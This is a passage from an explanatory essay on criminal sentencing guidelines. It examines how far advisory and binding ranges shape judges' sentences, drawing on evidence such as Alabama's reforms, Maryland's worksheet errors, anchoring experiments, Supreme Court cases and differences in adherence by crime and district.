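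Washington and Minnesota kept their binding ranges and allowed juries to find aggravating facts. Minnesota's legislature also widened the ranges to their present size in 2005, which let judges impose somewhat longer sentences without a jury finding. Some sentences that would previously have counted as departures now fell within the ranges, even though the judges who imposed them had not become more deferential to the guidelines.

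The rate of upward departures on the length of prison sentences in Minnesota fell from a high of 12 percent in 2000 to around 2 percent. The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission attributes the low rates since the mid-2000s to *Blakely*, higher recommended sentences and a new grid for sex offenses with tougher penalties. The wider ranges must have contributed too. A jury requirement makes an upward departure more work for everyone involved, so the fall is what we would expect if extra procedure discourages departures. But the peak came four years before *Blakely*, and these changes overlap too much to say how large an effect the jury requirement had.

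Other states made their binding sentence recommendations advisory. Tennessee and Indiana did so in 2005, the same year as *Booker*. Michigan's later change is the closest state parallel to the federal one. In *People v. Lockridge* (2015), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the state's guidelines were unconstitutional because facts found only by a judge could raise the range that the judge had to follow. Like the U.S. Supreme Court in *Booker*, it kept the scoring system and made the result advisory. Michigan judges must still calculate the range and take it into account, but they no longer need a substantial and compelling reason to depart from it. Appeals courts review departures for reasonableness.

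The parallel is limited because a federal range covers the whole prison term, while a Michigan range covers only the minimum term, after which the parole board can consider release. A Michigan judge who stays within the range therefore determines less of the punishment than a federal judge who does the same. This may make the recommendation easier to accept, whether it is binding or advisory.

### Alabama tried both

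Differences in departure rates between states have too many possible explanations. Alabama is more useful because it introduced voluntary guidelines and later made some of them binding. Edwards and colleagues used these changes to study 221,934 sentences by 355 judges between 2002 and 2015.

Until October 2006, Alabama judges could choose any sentence the statute allowed. The state then introduced worksheets for 26 felonies, including robbery, burglary, theft and drug offenses. Other felonies never had worksheets. Judges had to complete the worksheets but could disregard the results, and defendants and prosecutors generally could not appeal on that ground. In 2013 the recommendations became presumptive for many nonviolent crimes, and judges needed an aggravating or mitigating circumstance to depart from them.

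Those other felonies served as a comparison group in a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher measures how much the average sentence changed for the crimes with guidelines and subtracts the change for the crimes without them:

effect = (*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>) − (*U*<sub>after</sub> − *U*<sub>before</sub>)

Here *C* is the average sentence for covered crimes and *U* the average for uncovered ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* falls from 60 months to 50 and *U* from 40 to 37. The three-month fall in *U* looks like a general trend toward shorter sentences, so the estimated effect is a reduction of seven months.

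The change in sentences when guidelines took effect is closer to a measure of their influence than any departure rate. The average sentence fell by about seven months when voluntary guidelines were introduced. When the guidelines became presumptive, the average fell by almost two years, differences between judges narrowed substantially, and racial differences in sentence length shrank by about eight to twelve months. The results for voluntary guidelines were weaker, and some were not statistically significant.

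The two kinds of guidelines also seem to have affected different judges. The voluntary ones had their most statistically significant effect on judges of moderate severity, and the presumptive ones on judges who had previously been the harshest. That makes sense if harsh judges gave little weight to advice they disliked until the law required them to follow it. If a judge would impose 100 months and the worksheet recommends 60, the weighted-average model used earlier produces a sentence of 96 months when the recommendation has a weight of 0.1, and 68 months when it has a weight of 0.8. A moderate judge who would have imposed 66 months is only 6 months from the recommendation to begin with. But statistical significance also depends on how much sentences vary within each group, so the result does not prove that harsh judges ignored the voluntary guidelines.

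The estimates are valid only if sentences for covered and uncovered crimes would have followed the same trend without the guidelines. Alabama created its sentencing commission partly because its prisons were overcrowded. If judges were already becoming more lenient for that reason, especially toward thieves and drug offenders, the method would wrongly attribute some of that change to the guidelines. The voluntary and presumptive estimates also come from different mixtures of crimes, since the 2013 law left violent offenses under voluntary guidelines. The gap between seven months and almost two years is therefore not due only to the difference in legal force. One of the three researchers, Joseph Colquitt, chaired the state's sentencing commission, but the data include every sentence in the period, so they were not selected to favor its work.

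Even so, Alabama is better evidence about deference than the high compliance rates in Maryland and Virginia. Its judges appear to have changed their sentences in response to advice they were free to ignore, and to have changed them considerably more once they needed a reason to depart. Legal force probably increases a recommendation's influence, but it does not guarantee a high rate of agreement, as Minnesota's prison cases show, because prosecutors and judges can still find reasons to avoid a result that neither wants.

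## Whether the recommendation itself changes sentences

Alabama's judges changed their sentences when guidelines took effect, but a new sentencing system changes more than the recommended sentence. In most places, researchers can only observe that judges give longer sentences when the recommended range is higher. That could happen even if no judge read the range, because judges and the people who write guidelines mostly agree about which crimes are worse and react to the same events. If the public becomes alarmed about crack cocaine, for example, a legislature may raise the recommended sentences for it while judges become harsher on their own.

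Researchers can't easily change the recommendation in a real case while keeping everything else the same, but in Maryland this happened by accident in about one case in ten.

### Wrong ranges in Maryland

In Maryland's circuit courts, a lawyer or a probation agent scores the offense and the defendant's record, looks up the recommended sentencing range in a grid, and copies it onto a worksheet for the judge. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) looked for worksheets on which the range did not match the facts of the case.

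The researchers obtained records of 17,052 sentences that judges imposed between July 2001 and 2004 on men aged 18 to 35, each convicted on a single count. A computer recalculated every guideline range from the facts on the worksheet. Where the results differed, two interns found the original paper form. The researchers set aside cases in which the commission's staff had mistyped a correct worksheet, because the judge had seen the right range. The commission's executive director then reviewed a random 100 of the remaining cases. He disagreed with the researchers about 11 and could not settle another 20, so they refined their criteria.

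The final count was 1,714 wrong worksheets, or 10 percent. In 1,588 of them, someone had copied the wrong range from the grid. Most of the others had the wrong seriousness score, and 26 had addition errors.

Many of the mistakes were large. With the middle of the range counted as the recommendation, the correct recommendation averaged 45 months. Slightly more than half of the mistakes were too high, by an average of 27 months, and the rest were too low, by an average of 18 months. The medians were only 12 and 11 months, so a few very large mistakes raised the averages.

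Bushway and colleagues then split each recommendation into a correct part and a mistaken part and estimated how sentences varied with each:

sentence = *a* × (correct recommendation) + *h* × (months added by mistake) − *l* × (months left out by mistake) + other factors

The other factors include the defendant's age and race, the court, the date, the type of lawyer, and whether the defendant pleaded guilty. If judges ignored the worksheet, *h* and *l* should be about zero, though *a* could still be large because judges might agree with the guidelines. If judges simply followed the number on the worksheet, all three would be equal.

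| Type of crime | Each month correctly recommended | Each month added by mistake | Each month left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 11.8 days longer | 6.1 days longer | 6.7 days shorter |
| Violent | 21.5 days longer | 12.6 days longer | 21.7 days shorter |
| Property | 13.0 days longer | 0.5 days longer | 2.1 days shorter |

Suppose a drug defendant's correct recommendation is 24 months, but someone reads the wrong row of the grid and writes 36. By these estimates, his sentence would be about ten weeks longer than with a correct worksheet.

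The mistakes also give a value for *w*, the weight on the recommendation in the earlier model, because *w* is the share of a change in the recommendation that reaches the sentence. In drug cases, six days of each month's change reached the sentence, so *w* was about 0.2. Influence therefore explained only about half of the connection between recommendations and sentences in drug cases. The rest was agreement, because judges would have punished the more serious crimes more heavily anyway. In violent cases, *w* was about 0.4 for mistakes that were too high and 0.7 for mistakes that were too low.

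In summarizing their results, Bushway and colleagues report that a typical low mistake of 18 months cut the sentence by nearly 8 months, while a typical high mistake of 27 months added about 4. This suggests that judges accept mistaken leniency more readily than mistaken severity, but the estimates in their table support a weaker contrast. Multiplying each estimate by the average mistake for that type of crime, then averaging over all the mistakes, gives an effect of a little over five months in each direction.

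The difference is clearest in violent cases, where the average low mistake was 22 months and cut the sentence by an estimated 16 months or so. Even in violent cases, the difference disappears among defendants who pleaded guilty, whose sentences moved by about 14 days per mistaken month in either direction.

The effect on time served was weaker. Among 8,184 defendants whose time in custody the researchers could trace, each month added by mistake in a drug case meant about three more days served. They found no reliable effect in violent or property cases. Parole boards may have offset some of the mistakes, though the evidence for that is weak.

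Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) later published the study under the same title in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, with the same main conclusions.

### Were the mistakes accidental?

The estimates measure the recommendation's influence only if the worksheet mistakes were unrelated to how severely the judge already wanted to punish the defendant. Some comparisons raise doubts about this. About 80 percent of defendants whose range was too high had pleaded guilty, compared with about 70 percent of those whose range was correct. In violent cases, 71 percent of defendants whose range was too high were Black, compared with 61 percent of those with correct worksheets.

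Most of these differences faded when Bushway and colleagues accounted for other features of the case. Race no longer predicted high mistakes in violent cases. Cases with and without mistakes did not differ significantly in a joint test of the measured characteristics. Mistakes were less common for offenses that a court saw often. In drug cases they were more common when a defense lawyer filled in the form, as expected if people were misreading an unfamiliar table.

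One pattern remained, an association in drug cases between guilty pleas and ranges that were too high. Perhaps some lawyers agreed on a lesser charge with a longer sentence, then wrote down a range to match. The "mistake" would then record the deal, and the study would overstate the worksheet's influence. But if such deals explained the result, mistakes that raised the range should matter most among guilty pleas. In drug cases, they mattered less among guilty pleas, at 4.3 days per month compared with 6.1 overall.

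The researchers also ran the analysis on fake mistakes. They took the 15,338 cases with correct worksheets, labeled some at random as too high or too low, and divided the true recommendation into a "correct" and a "mistaken" part. The fake extra months affected sentences about as strongly as the other months did. Real mistakes had a weaker effect, at least in drug and property cases, so they were not simply correct recommendations that the researchers had mislabeled.

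This test cannot rule out a mixture of deliberate and accidental mistakes. If half of the drug mistakes were deliberate and judges followed them as usual, while the other half were accidents that judges ignored, the average effect would also be about six days. But most of the mistakes look like misreadings of a grid, and mistakes that made the recommendation too low had a similar effect in drug cases, though they were not linked to guilty pleas. The study remains the most direct evidence from real cases that an advisory recommendation changes sentences.

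### Does experience weaken the pull?

Bushway and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect in property cases to judges' experience. Many circuit judges previously served in lower courts that handle a lot of theft, so they already know what a typical case deserves. Judges seem to rely more on the worksheet for violent crimes, which are rarer and harder to score.

The property result is less certain than it looks. For ranges that were too high, the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect like the one in drug cases. For ranges that were too low, the estimate is compatible with anything from a 14-day cut to a 10-day increase in the sentence for each month of error. In a different statistical model, ranges that were too low did shorten property sentences.

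Drug cases also fit the theory poorly. If familiarity weakened the recommendation's pull, drug cases should have shown the least of it, because they were by far the most familiar to the circuit courts. By the researchers' measure, a court hearing a drug case had already seen an average of 297 similar convictions that year, compared with 13 for a violent case and 10 for a property case. The researchers also tested whether mistakes mattered less for common offenses within each type of crime and found only mixed support. In violent cases, the response to low mistakes even appears to have been stronger for offenses the court saw more often.

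The study may also miss some of the guidelines' influence on experienced judges. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of thieves may remember the correct range and ignore a wrong one, so the mistake has no effect even though the guidelines still guide the sentence. Any judge who notices a mistake will discount it, so the study probably understates how much a correct recommendation influences judges.

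### Experiments on anchoring

Anchoring, the tendency of numerical judgments to shift toward a number seen earlier, could explain why a wrong range changes a sentence. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on, then asked for their best estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

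Judges are not immune. Bennett (2014), in *Confronting Cognitive “Anchoring Effect” and “Blind Spot” Biases In Federal Sentencing*, reviews several experiments in which researchers gave judges the same case with different numbers attached:

- German judges read about a rape case in which the prosecutor asked for either 2 or 34 months. The higher request raised the average sentence by more than 50 percent.
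- German judges and prosecutors imagined a call from a journalist who asked whether the sentence would be above or below one year, or above or below three. Their average sentences were 25.4 and 33.4 months.
- In another German study, participants set the prosecutor's request themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded. The result still affected the sentence.
- In the United States, 167 federal magistrate judges valued the injuries of a man who could no longer use his legs. Some first had to rule on a plainly meritless claim that the case was worth less than $75,000. They awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from the others.

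In the journalist experiment, raising the number in the question by 24 months raised the sentence by 8 months. The number therefore had a weight of about one-third, between the Maryland estimates for drug and violent crimes, even though the journalist had no authority over the case.

These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Maryland study because the researchers assigned the numbers at random. But the judges were reading short written cases, with no defendant present and no possibility of appeal. The numbers also had little or no relevance to the case, whereas a guideline range reflects how an expert commission ranks the crime, and federal law requires the judge to consider it. A judge who moves toward the range may therefore be doing so deliberately and for good reasons.

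In a 2013 opinion that Bennett quotes, Judge Guido Calabresi approved of judges who use the guidelines as advice, but worried about those who "irrationally assign too much weight to the guidelines range" because it supplies the first numbers. Either kind of judge might give a different sentence when the range changes. The Maryland study doesn't distinguish between them, since a judge who trusts an official worksheet has no reason to suspect that the range is wrong.

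The German experiments also conflict with the idea that experience weakens the effect. Experienced judges were as susceptible as novices and felt more certain of their answers. The findings can be reconciled if judges are protected by knowing the usual sentence for the crime at hand, rather than by years on the bench. In negotiation research that Bennett cites, opening offers had less influence on experienced negotiators and on people who had other relevant numbers to consider.

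Anchoring can therefore be used to argue for guidelines as well as against them, since a judge without a range still hears a number from the prosecutor. Jeffrey Rachlinski and his colleagues, who ran the American experiments, argue on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that well-designed guidelines can limit the influence of irrelevant numbers.

### Judge Bennett's explanation for the small effect of *Booker*

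Mark Bennett, a federal trial judge in Iowa who had sentenced more than 4,000 defendants, wrote an article to explain why sentences changed so little after *Booker* even though many judges disliked the guidelines. The average federal sentence was 49 months both between *Koon* and the PROTECT Act, when the range was binding, and in the nearly four years after *Gall*. Below-range sentences without government support rose only from 15.4 to 17.4 percent. Bennett attributes this mainly to anchoring, which he thinks judges cannot easily notice in themselves. Michael Yaeger, a lawyer, argues similarly in *Challenging Sentencing Guidelines With Comparable Cases* (2021) that calculating and considering a range is enough to anchor a judge.

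The national figures are weaker evidence for this than Bennett suggests. The earlier 15.4 percent probably includes many departures that prosecutors requested, because the Commission did not yet separate these well. By the estimates given above, judges' own overrides rose from 11.5 percent in 2001 to 19.3 percent after *Gall*. Judges also have other reasons to stay near the range. A within-range sentence is safer on appeal and usually needs less explanation, and many judges think the range is right.

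Bennett's proposed remedy is more useful. Presentence reports give the guideline calculation early, before the defendant's family, health, education and work history. He would move the calculation to the end, so that the judge would read everything else and write down a tentative sentencing range before looking at the guideline range. If the two differed, the judge would have to ask why.

That procedure would also record what sentence the judge favored before seeing the recommendation, which departure statistics lack. Suppose a judge writes down 40 months for our bank robber, then sees the range of 57 to 71 and imposes 50. Measured from the bottom of the range, the judge has moved 10 of the 17 months toward the recommendation, giving it a weight of about 0.6. The measure would be imperfect because writing down a number might make the judge reluctant to change it, and experienced judges could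 often guess the range. A trial that randomly assigned reports in the old or new order would show whether the order matters.

### *Peugh* and *Molina-Martinez*

The Supreme Court has twice decided whether an advisory range affects sentences enough to matter legally. *Peugh* (2013) concerned the constitutional ban on increasing the punishment for a crime after it was committed. When Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud, the Manual recommended 30 to 37 months. By his sentencing, it recommended 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The government argued that a range the judge was free to reject could not increase his punishment.

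The Court disagreed, five to four. Judges must start from the range and keep it in mind throughout, and courts of appeals use it as a benchmark. Even a judge who departs from the range usually explains the sentence by reference to it, so the range is still part of the basis for the sentence. A higher range therefore created a "sufficient risk" of a higher sentence.

Saul Molina-Martinez's case came closer to a natural experiment. He pleaded guilty to being in the country unlawfully after deportation. The probation office counted his five burglary sentences separately, but they should have counted as one because he received them all on the same day. The error gave him 11 criminal history points for the burglaries instead of 5, and a guidelines range of 77 to 96 months instead of 70 to 87. Nobody noticed the error. The prosecutor asked for 96 months, the defense asked for 77, and the judge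 imposed 77 without explaining why.

Because 77 months was inside both ranges, the court of appeals required additional evidence that the mistake had affected the sentence. Justice Kennedy (2016) rejected that rule in *Molina-Martinez v. United States*, writing that a wrong, higher range will usually be enough by itself to show a reasonable probability of a different sentence. Judges often say little when they stay inside the range, so proof of the guidelines' influence is least likely to exist in the cases where that influence was strongest. A judge can still defeat the inference by explaining that the sentence would have been the same under any range.

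SCOTUSblog's *Molina-Martinez v. United States* records that all eight sitting justices agreed with the result, but Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas joined only part of the opinion. Alito, joined by Thomas, objected to predicting how often such mistakes would matter, since judges might come to rely on the guidelines less.

Kennedy supported his conclusion with the Commission's statistics, including one showing that judges had sentenced outside the range without a government motion in fewer than 20 percent of cases since 2007. Those figures measure agreement with the range, so they add little evidence that it changes sentences. The sentence itself is better evidence, because 77 months was exactly the bottom of the mistaken range, which would be a coincidence if the judge had chosen it independently. If this judge wanted the lowest recommended sentence, the scoring error added seven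 months to Molina-Martinez's sentence. But the Court only had to find a reasonable probability of some effect, and neither decision includes an estimate of how large the effect usually is.

### What a change in the drug ranges can show

A deliberate change to the guidelines can also test whether the recommendation affects sentences, because the recommendation changes while the crime stays the same. When the Commission lowered most drug offense levels by two in 2014, a category II defendant who would have been at level 29 moved to level 27, and the guideline minimum fell from 97 months to 78. Sentences for such defendants should have stayed the same if judges ignored the minimum, and fallen by about nine and a half months if judges gave it half the weight.

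The gap between drug sentences and guideline minimums narrowed after 2014, but moving the minimum toward the sentences judges already prefer narrows the gap even if they ignore the grid. A useful test would compare sentences for the same drug, quantity and criminal record just before and after the amendment. It would have to exclude cases in which a mandatory minimum set the sentence, since the Commission cannot lower those minimums. Other changes in drug policy at about the same time would still complicate the result. Bushway and colleagues cite Kessler and Piehl (1998), who found that policy changes in the early 1980s that raised recommended punishments also raised sentences for the affected crimes.

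Retroactive amendments come closer to holding the case fixed. When the Commission lowers a range and makes the change retroactive, as it did with the 2014 amendment, prisoners can ask a court for a shorter sentence. The defendant, the crime and the original judge's reasons are the same, and only the range is different. In *Hughes v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sentence qualifies for a reduction if the range was a basis for the judge's decision. Sentences the parties agreed on in a binding plea can also qualify on this basis.

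Even these reductions are biased evidence of influence. The hearing takes place only because the range fell, so everyone involved expects the sentence to fall too, and the judge normally cannot go below the new minimum. A reduction shows that the judge was willing to apply the new range, but it does not necessarily show that the old range influenced the original sentence.

### Federal crimes without a guideline

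A few federal crimes have no guideline of their own. Many are state crimes, such as child abuse or repeated drunk driving, that are prosecuted in federal court because they happened on tribal land or a military base. The judge is supposed to apply the guideline for the most similar federal crime. If none is similar enough, the judge uses only the general sentencing statute and the wide limits set by state law.

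Merchant (2025) collected 434 such cases from fiscal years 2016 through 2021 and compared sentences for the same kinds of crime with and without a guideline. In 27 cases of physical child abuse, judges borrowed the guideline for assault or aggravated assault, and the average sentence was 23.3 months, with a median of 12. In 14 others they used no guideline, and the average was 46.9 months, with a median of 24. Sentences without a guideline also varied more, from probation to 180 months for broadly similar conduct.

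This is the opposite of what critics of harsh guidelines would expect, but it fits the idea that a low recommendation holds sentences down, because the assault guideline can start at zero months for someone with little or no record.

However, a few very long sentences explain much of the difference in averages. Two 180-month sentences make up more than half of the no-guideline group's total. Excluding 180-month sentences from both groups, the average is about 25 months without the guideline and about 17 with it.

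Other crimes do not show a consistent pattern. For child endangerment, such as driving drunk with a child in the car, the average sentence was 16.1 months with a guideline and 8.7 without. Leaving out one 120-month sentence reduces the guideline average to about 8 months, and the gap almost disappears. For drunk driving, sentences without a guideline had a higher average, 21.8 months compared with 15.8, but a lower median. This comparison is also odd because all the guideline cases involved accidents, while nearly all the others involved no injury.

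The larger problem is that nobody assigned the guidelines at random. A judge who finds a beating too brutal to compare with ordinary assault may both reject the assault guideline and impose a long sentence. Merchant tried to correct for this by rating severity on a six-point scale. Cases without a guideline were somewhat more severe, averaging 4 compared with 3.2, and their defendants had slightly longer records. When cases are grouped by severity and record, no group has more than two without a guideline. At severity level 2, for defendants in category I, six sentences with a guideline averaged 11 months and two without one averaged 60. At level 5 the order reversed, and sentences averaged about 60 months with a guideline and 7 without.

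In 63 percent of the physical abuse cases with a guideline, the parties had also agreed on which one to use as part of a plea agreement. They may have chosen it to reach a sentence they had already settled on, in which case the sentence determined the range. Merchant's comparison is a warning that judges without guidelines are not always more lenient, but it is much weaker evidence that guidelines influence sentences than Maryland's mistakes are.

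### Showing judges what other judges did

In one of Merchant's cases, a judge sentenced Craig Morrison to 300 months for abusing his girlfriend's three-year-old son. Morrison's lawyer pointed to shorter sentences in the same region. The court of appeals replied that the relevant differences were national, but nobody had the national figures. Merchant puts the average for similar offenses at 35 to 60 months.

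For crimes that do have a guideline, the Commission now supplies this kind of information through an online tool, Judiciary Sentencing Information (JSIN). A judge or lawyer can enter a guideline, an offense level and a criminal history category and see the sentences that past defendants in the same box received. Someone preparing for our bank robber's hearing could look up robbery at level 24 in category II. If the average were 50 months, the judge would have a second official number, seven months below the bottom of the range.

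There is reason to expect judges to pay attention to information about sentences in similar cases. Gerard Lynch, a federal judge, wrote in 2005 that the question judges most often ask about a sentence is what other judges have done in such cases. The Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review* quotes a passage in which he describes judges as "highly responsive" both to advisory guidelines and to this information. The negotiation research also suggests that a second relevant number weakens the influence of the first. Bennett recommended adding other figures to the presentence report for that reason.

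No study appears to have measured whether JSIN draws sentences away from the guideline range. National departure rates cannot isolate its effect, because the tool appeared in 2021, when the pandemic, the caseload and the Justice Department's charging policy were also affecting sentences. A better test would be to show some judges the past sentences JSIN reports and withhold them from others in otherwise similar cases.

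The tool may also reinforce the range. Many judges sentence at the exact guideline minimum, so in some boxes of the grid the typical past sentence may simply be that minimum. Past sentences below the minimum still partly reflect the range. If every judge privately thought this robber deserved 30 months but gave equal weight to the 57-month minimum, they would all impose 43.5 months. The next judge to look up the average would reasonably assume that the other judges thought 43.5 months was right, even though they all thought he deserved 30.

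## Which recommendations are rejected, and by which judges

Federal judges follow some recommendations much more often than others. In fiscal year 2025, 69.8 percent of immigration sentences fell inside the guideline range, compared with 37.8 percent of child pornography sentences and 24.7 percent of tax sentences. Adherence also depends on the district and, within a single courthouse, on the judge.

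### Agreement by type of crime

Prosecutors lower the within-range rate much more for some crimes than for others. The table below, calculated from U.S. Sentencing Commission figures, shows how the rate changes when we leave out substantial-assistance and early disposition departures, two kinds of below-range sentence that prosecutors control.

| Type of crime | Within range | Substantial assistance or early disposition | Within range, without those cases | Variances |
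|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 24.7% | 14.9% | 29.0% | 57.9% |
| Drug trafficking | 29.0% | 24.0% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Child pornography | 37.8% | 1.8% | 38.5% | 57.1% |
| Fraud, theft and embezzlement | 42.4% | 13.9% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Firearms | 50.0% | 5.3% | 52.8% | 41.1% |
| Immigration | 69.8% | 13.9% | 81.1% | 14.2% |

The rates for drug trafficking and child pornography are almost nine points apart in the first column, but they are nearly equal without the prosecutors' departures. Almost a quarter of drug trafficking defendants got a lower sentence through one of these two kinds of departure. Hardly any child pornography defendants did, so their low rate must come mostly from variances.

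Prosecutors also sponsored 36 percent of downward variances nationally, but the Commission's tables don't divide that figure by crime. If the share were the same for every crime, downward variances on the judge's own initiative would make up about 27 percent of drug trafficking sentences, 35 percent of child pornography sentences and 36 percent of tax sentences. The share surely varies by crime, but it would have to vary widely to reverse the order.

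Judges who reject the range sometimes think it is too low. About 45 percent of variances in immigration cases were above the range, compared with about 2 percent (five of 237) in tax cases.

High agreement can also mean that the judge had no choice, because a statute can fix the sentence even though the guidelines are advisory. In 2025, 46 defendants had been convicted only of aggravated identity theft, which carries a fixed two-year term by statute. Judges sentenced 43 of them within the guideline range, and the other three had helped prosecutors.

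Judges' recorded reasons suggest that many overrides are based on facts the score leaves out. In the 17,687 downward variances of 2025, judges cited the defendant's history and characteristics 11,973 times, family ties 4,414 times and age 3,298 times. The score mostly omits family ties by design, so a judge can cite them without disputing the crime's ranking on the grid.

Judges seem to rarely disagree openly with a guideline. Such disagreement is not among the reasons they cited at least 480 times for downward variances, so at most about 3 percent of those variances list it. Judges probably disagree more often than they say, because a reason specific to the defendant is easier to defend on appeal than an objection to the guideline itself.

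### *Kimbrough* and the guidelines judges dispute

A judge can reject a recommendation because the defendant is unusual or because the judge thinks the guideline is wrong even for ordinary defendants. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the second reason can justify a variance.

Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty to dealing crack and powder cocaine and to a related firearms offense. His guidelines range was 228 to 270 months. The guidelines treated one gram of crack like 100 grams of powder. If all his cocaine had been powder, the range would have been 97 to 106 months. The judge thought the crack ranges unjust and imposed 180 months, the lowest sentence the statutes allowed. The court of appeals reversed, holding that disagreement with the crack ratio could not justify a sentence outside the range.

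The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, seven to two. It noted that the Commission had taken the ratio from a 1986 statute on mandatory minimums, not from past sentences or its own research, and had later told Congress several times that the ratio was too severe. The Court suggested that appeals courts might look more closely at a judge's policy disagreement when the Commission had used its own expertise. In *Spears v. United States* (2009), it confirmed that a judge may reject the crack ratio in every case and use a different one.

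Many judges make a similar objection to the child pornography guideline, which Congress has repeatedly pushed upward. Its points include increases for features that may once have marked out the worst offenders but now describe most of them. Take a man with no record who pleads guilty to possessing more than 600 images:

| Step | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base offense level for possession | 18 | 18 |
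| Images of children under 12 | +2 | 20 |
| Violent or sadistic images | +4 | 24 |
| Use of a computer | +2 | 26 |
| 600 images or more | +5 | 31 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | −3 | 28 |

His range is 78 to 97 months. Without the seven levels added for the computer and the number of images, it would be 37 to 46 months. Almost everyone who commits this crime now uses a computer or a phone, and large collections are easy to download, so those levels do little to distinguish offenders. In 2025 the median downward variance for child pornography was 37 months, or a third of the guideline minimum. Judges who varied downward still imposed long sentences, with a median of 72 months.

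Critics of the fraud guideline object that it relies too heavily on the amount of money lost, which can add up to 30 offense levels. An employee who processed invoices for a fraudulent company can receive the same increase for loss as the owner who kept the money, although other adjustments may give them different ranges. Suppose a man in criminal history category I, with one minor earlier conviction, pleads guilty to a fraud that cost its victims $1.6 million. Under the 2025 Manual, the loss adds 16 levels, and his range is 33 to 41 months. Without that increase, it would be 0 to 6 months. Because nearly all of his recommended sentence depends on the loss, a judge who considers loss a poor measure of the man's guilt has little reason to stay near the range.

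Judges who dispute particular guidelines may still want to keep the system. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013) cites a 2010 Commission survey in which 75 percent of federal trial judges said the advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing. Only 3 percent preferred the earlier, binding guidelines.

### Whether overrides led to corrections

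The first commissioners expected to learn from departures where the guidelines needed revision. If that process works, the recommendations that judges reject should eventually change. The three disputed guidelines have had different histories.

The recommended sentences for crack cocaine fell substantially, but judges' use of *Kimbrough* cannot have started the change. The Commission had asked Congress to reduce the crack ratio as early as 1995, and it lowered the crack ranges by two levels in November 2007, a month before the decision. In 2010 Congress cut the ratio in the statute from 100 to 1 to about 18 to 1, and the Commission changed the guideline to match. Congress had faced years of public criticism of the ratio's effect on Black defendants, and overrides after *Kimbrough* may have added to the pressure.

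**Child pornography.** Judges' overrides of this guideline have not produced a comparable correction. The Commission told Congress in 2012 that the guideline was out of date and no longer distinguished well between offenders, which is largely what judges had been saying. But the 2025 Manual still included the increases for computers and image counts. Congress had written some of the increases itself and ordered others, so the Commission is not free to rewrite the guideline.

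The Commission has more control over the loss table for economic crime and has revised it a little at a time. Its 2026 amendments raise the loss thresholds for both robbery and economic crime. If a higher threshold moves the man with the $1.6 million fraud down one step, his offense level drops by two and his range falls to 27–33 months.

That change makes the recommendation less severe, but it doesn't fully answer the judges' objection. The Commission last adjusted these thresholds for inflation in 2015, and prices have risen by more than a third since then. A fraud of the same real value could therefore score higher in 2025 than it did ten years earlier. Raising the thresholds mostly corrects for inflation, and loss remains the main influence on the range.

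It will also be hard to tell from the within-range rate whether the amendment satisfies judges, because lowering a range brings inside it some sentences they were already giving, as happened when the drug ranges were lowered in 2014.

The Commission can thus learn from overrides which recommendations judges dislike, but overrides do not seem to correct the recommendations themselves. A bad recommendation can survive for decades when the body that wants to fix it lacks the power to do so.

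### Western Texas and Northern California

In 2025, 76.4 percent of sentences in the Western District of Texas were within the guideline range, compared with 11.8 percent (43 of 364) in the Northern District of California, even though both districts use the same Manual.

The mix of crimes accounts for some of the 64.6-point gap between these two districts, since Western Texas lies on the Mexican border and handles a very large number of immigration cases. But nationally, the within-range rates for immigration and for all other crimes were only 29.5 points apart, less than half that gap.

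A different mix of other crimes can't explain Northern California's rate either. The lowest national rate for any type of crime was 22.6 percent, for bribery and corruption. Even a district that sentenced only bribery and corruption cases would be expected to have almost twice Northern California's rate. This calculation is rough because cases within a category differ, and because Western Texas alone supplied 15 percent of the cases behind the national figures.

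Prosecutors explain nearly all of the difference among the districts along the border:

| District | Within range | Early disposition departure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 27.4% | 48.1% | 75.5% |
| Arizona | 37.1% | 41.0% | 78.1% |
| New Mexico | 63.9% | 18.4% | 82.3% |
| Western Texas | 76.4% | 0.1% | 76.5% |
| Southern Texas | 69.6% | 2.6% | 72.2% |

Southern California's within-range rate is 49 points below Western Texas's, but the gap shrinks to one point when we add early disposition cases to the within-range cases. Prosecutors routinely offered early disposition discounts in San Diego but almost never in San Antonio, so judges in the two places may have very similar attitudes to the guidelines.

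Local prosecutors also differ in how they reward cooperation. In North Dakota, 35.7 percent of defendants received a substantial-assistance departure, compared with 0.4 percent in South Dakota (two of 504). Differences in how much defendants helped are unlikely to explain a ninetyfold gap.

In Northern California, though, variances made up 71.7 percent of sentences, departures for substantial assistance made up only 12.1 percent, and there were no early disposition departures. Georgia's Southern and Northern Districts show a similar contrast, although they share a court of appeals. The within-range rate was 75.0 percent in the Southern District and 35.1 percent in the Northern District, where judges varied in 55.8 percent of cases. Such gaps look more like differences between judges, but district figures cannot confirm this, because prosecutors may have agreed to many of the variances and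 the two courts hear different cases.

### Judges who receive cases by lot

Comparing judges in the same courthouse removes much of this difficulty, since these judges work with the same prosecutors and hear cases from the same area. Many federal courts also assign cases at random, so with enough cases, each judge should receive about the same mix of serious and minor crimes. If one judge's average sentence is then much longer than a colleague's, the difference is probably due to the judges rather than their cases.

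Before the guidelines, the best-known evidence of differences between judges came from an experiment. Researchers sent identical presentence reports to 50 judges in and around New York and asked what sentence each would give. In one case the answers ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. But the judges answered by mail, without seeing a defendant, and they made different guesses about when parole officials would release the prisoner.

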